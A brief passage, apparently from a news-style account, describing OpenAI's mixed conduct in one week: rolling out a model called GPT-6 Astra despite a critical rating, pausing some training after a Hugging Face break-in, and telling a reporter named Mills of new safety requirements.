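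OpenAI's conduct that week was mixed. It had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, despite the model's critical rating, only days before the essay appeared. But it had also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, a delay its rivals could use. In November a spokesperson told Mills that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.
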